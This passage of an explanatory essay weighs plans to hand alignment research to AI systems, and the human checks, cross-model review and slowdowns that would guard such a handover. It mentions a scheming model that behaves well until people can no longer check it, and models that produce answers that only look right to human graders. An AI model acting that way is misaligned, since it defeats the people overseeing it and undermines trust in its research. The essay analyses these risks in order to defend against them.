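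Human supervisors don't check every small choice a junior researcher makes either. So the strength of Pfau's objection depends on how similar the mistakes of different AI models doing research are, and on whether later work exposes them. Scientists could measure the similarity on problems with known answers. If different models make quite different mistakes, Leike's approach looks much better.

### Automating the easier research first

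Carlsmith would automate alignment research in order, from the kind that is easiest for people to evaluate to the hardest. In the easiest kind, researchers try to improve a number, such as a model's rate of lying. Much other research resembles ordinary biology or physics, where researchers have to interpret the results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. In the hardest kind, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Examples include a theory of how future systems might deceive their developers and an overall argument that a system is safe.

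Under this proposal, AI would first do a huge amount of research of the two easier kinds, much of it to find better ways of judging the third. Agents could run thousands of experiments on debate or on dividing up tasks, including versions nobody has thought of yet. They could also study how models generalise. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. A developer could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If the skill carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to level 3.

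Carlsmith accepts that a scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well until people could no longer check. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the test can also fail with an honest model. A model that has learned to write answers that look right to people will do well at levels 1 and 2, where people can tell whether an answer is right, and may fail at level 3, where they can't. Another objection is that a researcher can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a safety argument has overlooked something, but has nothing to check when the reviewer says that nothing is missing.

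Carlsmith takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies want AI to do biology and to improve AI itself, both of which require telling good research from bad, so they will put a lot of effort into evaluation, and alignment researchers can use the results. The incentives may not help in time, though, because a company could automate AI development long before it automates biology. The stakes are also lower in AI development than in alignment research, because a company that ruins a training run by following bad advice loses money and starts again.

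Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it seems. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, but agrees that assessing that system would be partly conceptual, because somebody would have to fit many kinds of evidence together. On both views, people would have to do this step themselves, at least for the first handover, and the ten-study example shows that it is fragile.

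### Four precautions and their costs

A company could keep people in charge of decisions that have no score, such as which problems to study, what a result implies, and whether to release a system. This precaution relies on premises 4 and 5, because if training had given models good judgment in some other way, the company would gain little from overruling them. It also helps only if people judge better than the models, or at least differently. Premise 1 gives reason to doubt this, and the safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* barely agreed with one another.

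In the example where research goes ten times faster, people already account for half the time, so any extra checking they do slows the work directly. Because of Pfau's objection, they would have to do some extra checking. They could inspect a random sample of an agent's small choices, or require agents to point out the decisions that mattered most, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The second method takes less of people's time but relies on the agent knowing which decisions those were.

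Using dissimilar models to do the research and to check it relies on premise 2. If a model's mistakes come from what its training rewarded, models with different training should make different mistakes. The benefit could be large, since splitting the studies between two separate assumptions cut the risk from 9.1% to 1.1% in the ten-study example. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and in the study by Gu and colleagues, two companies' models rated research ideas very similarly.

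A developer can measure how much a second model adds as a check by testing both models on problems with known answers. Suppose each gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of the problems. If both are wrong on 8%, the second model catches few of the first one's mistakes. To get a second model that makes different mistakes, a company would have to train another one on different data, use an older and weaker one, or give a competitor's model access to its secrets.

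Another precaution is to test AI on research that people have finished but that the model hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a project and comparing what it does next with what the human team did. They also propose asking agents to forecast groups of related events, to test whether the agents can combine connected evidence. In a third test, one team hides errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI. This measures the quality of the review, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

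These tests supply some of the feedback that premise 3 says is missing. They are useful only if premise 4 is at least partly false, because skill on finished problems has to carry over to open ones. Like an employer who sees only the people hired, they cover only projects that somebody chose to pursue and managed to complete. Good test material is also scarce. Each new model has probably been trained on accounts of the projects used to test the last one, and grading takes up the time of the few people who know the answers. Kirgis and colleagues needed researchers with unpublished papers, and had two papers to work with.

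Finally, companies could slow the handover. This relies on premises 3 and 6. A company needs more evidence before each step when the signs of bad judgment are late, hidden or dangerous to wait for. If it could detect bad judgment quickly and safely, it could proceed and correct its mistakes. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of misalignment incidents.

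A slower handover delays whatever benefits more capable AI would bring, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful competitors. It could even make matters worse if it applied only to safety research, because people would be doing that research by hand while AI continued to speed up everything else, which the plan was meant to prevent. To avoid this, companies would also have to slow their work on more capable models, and use the time to gather evidence they would otherwise lack.
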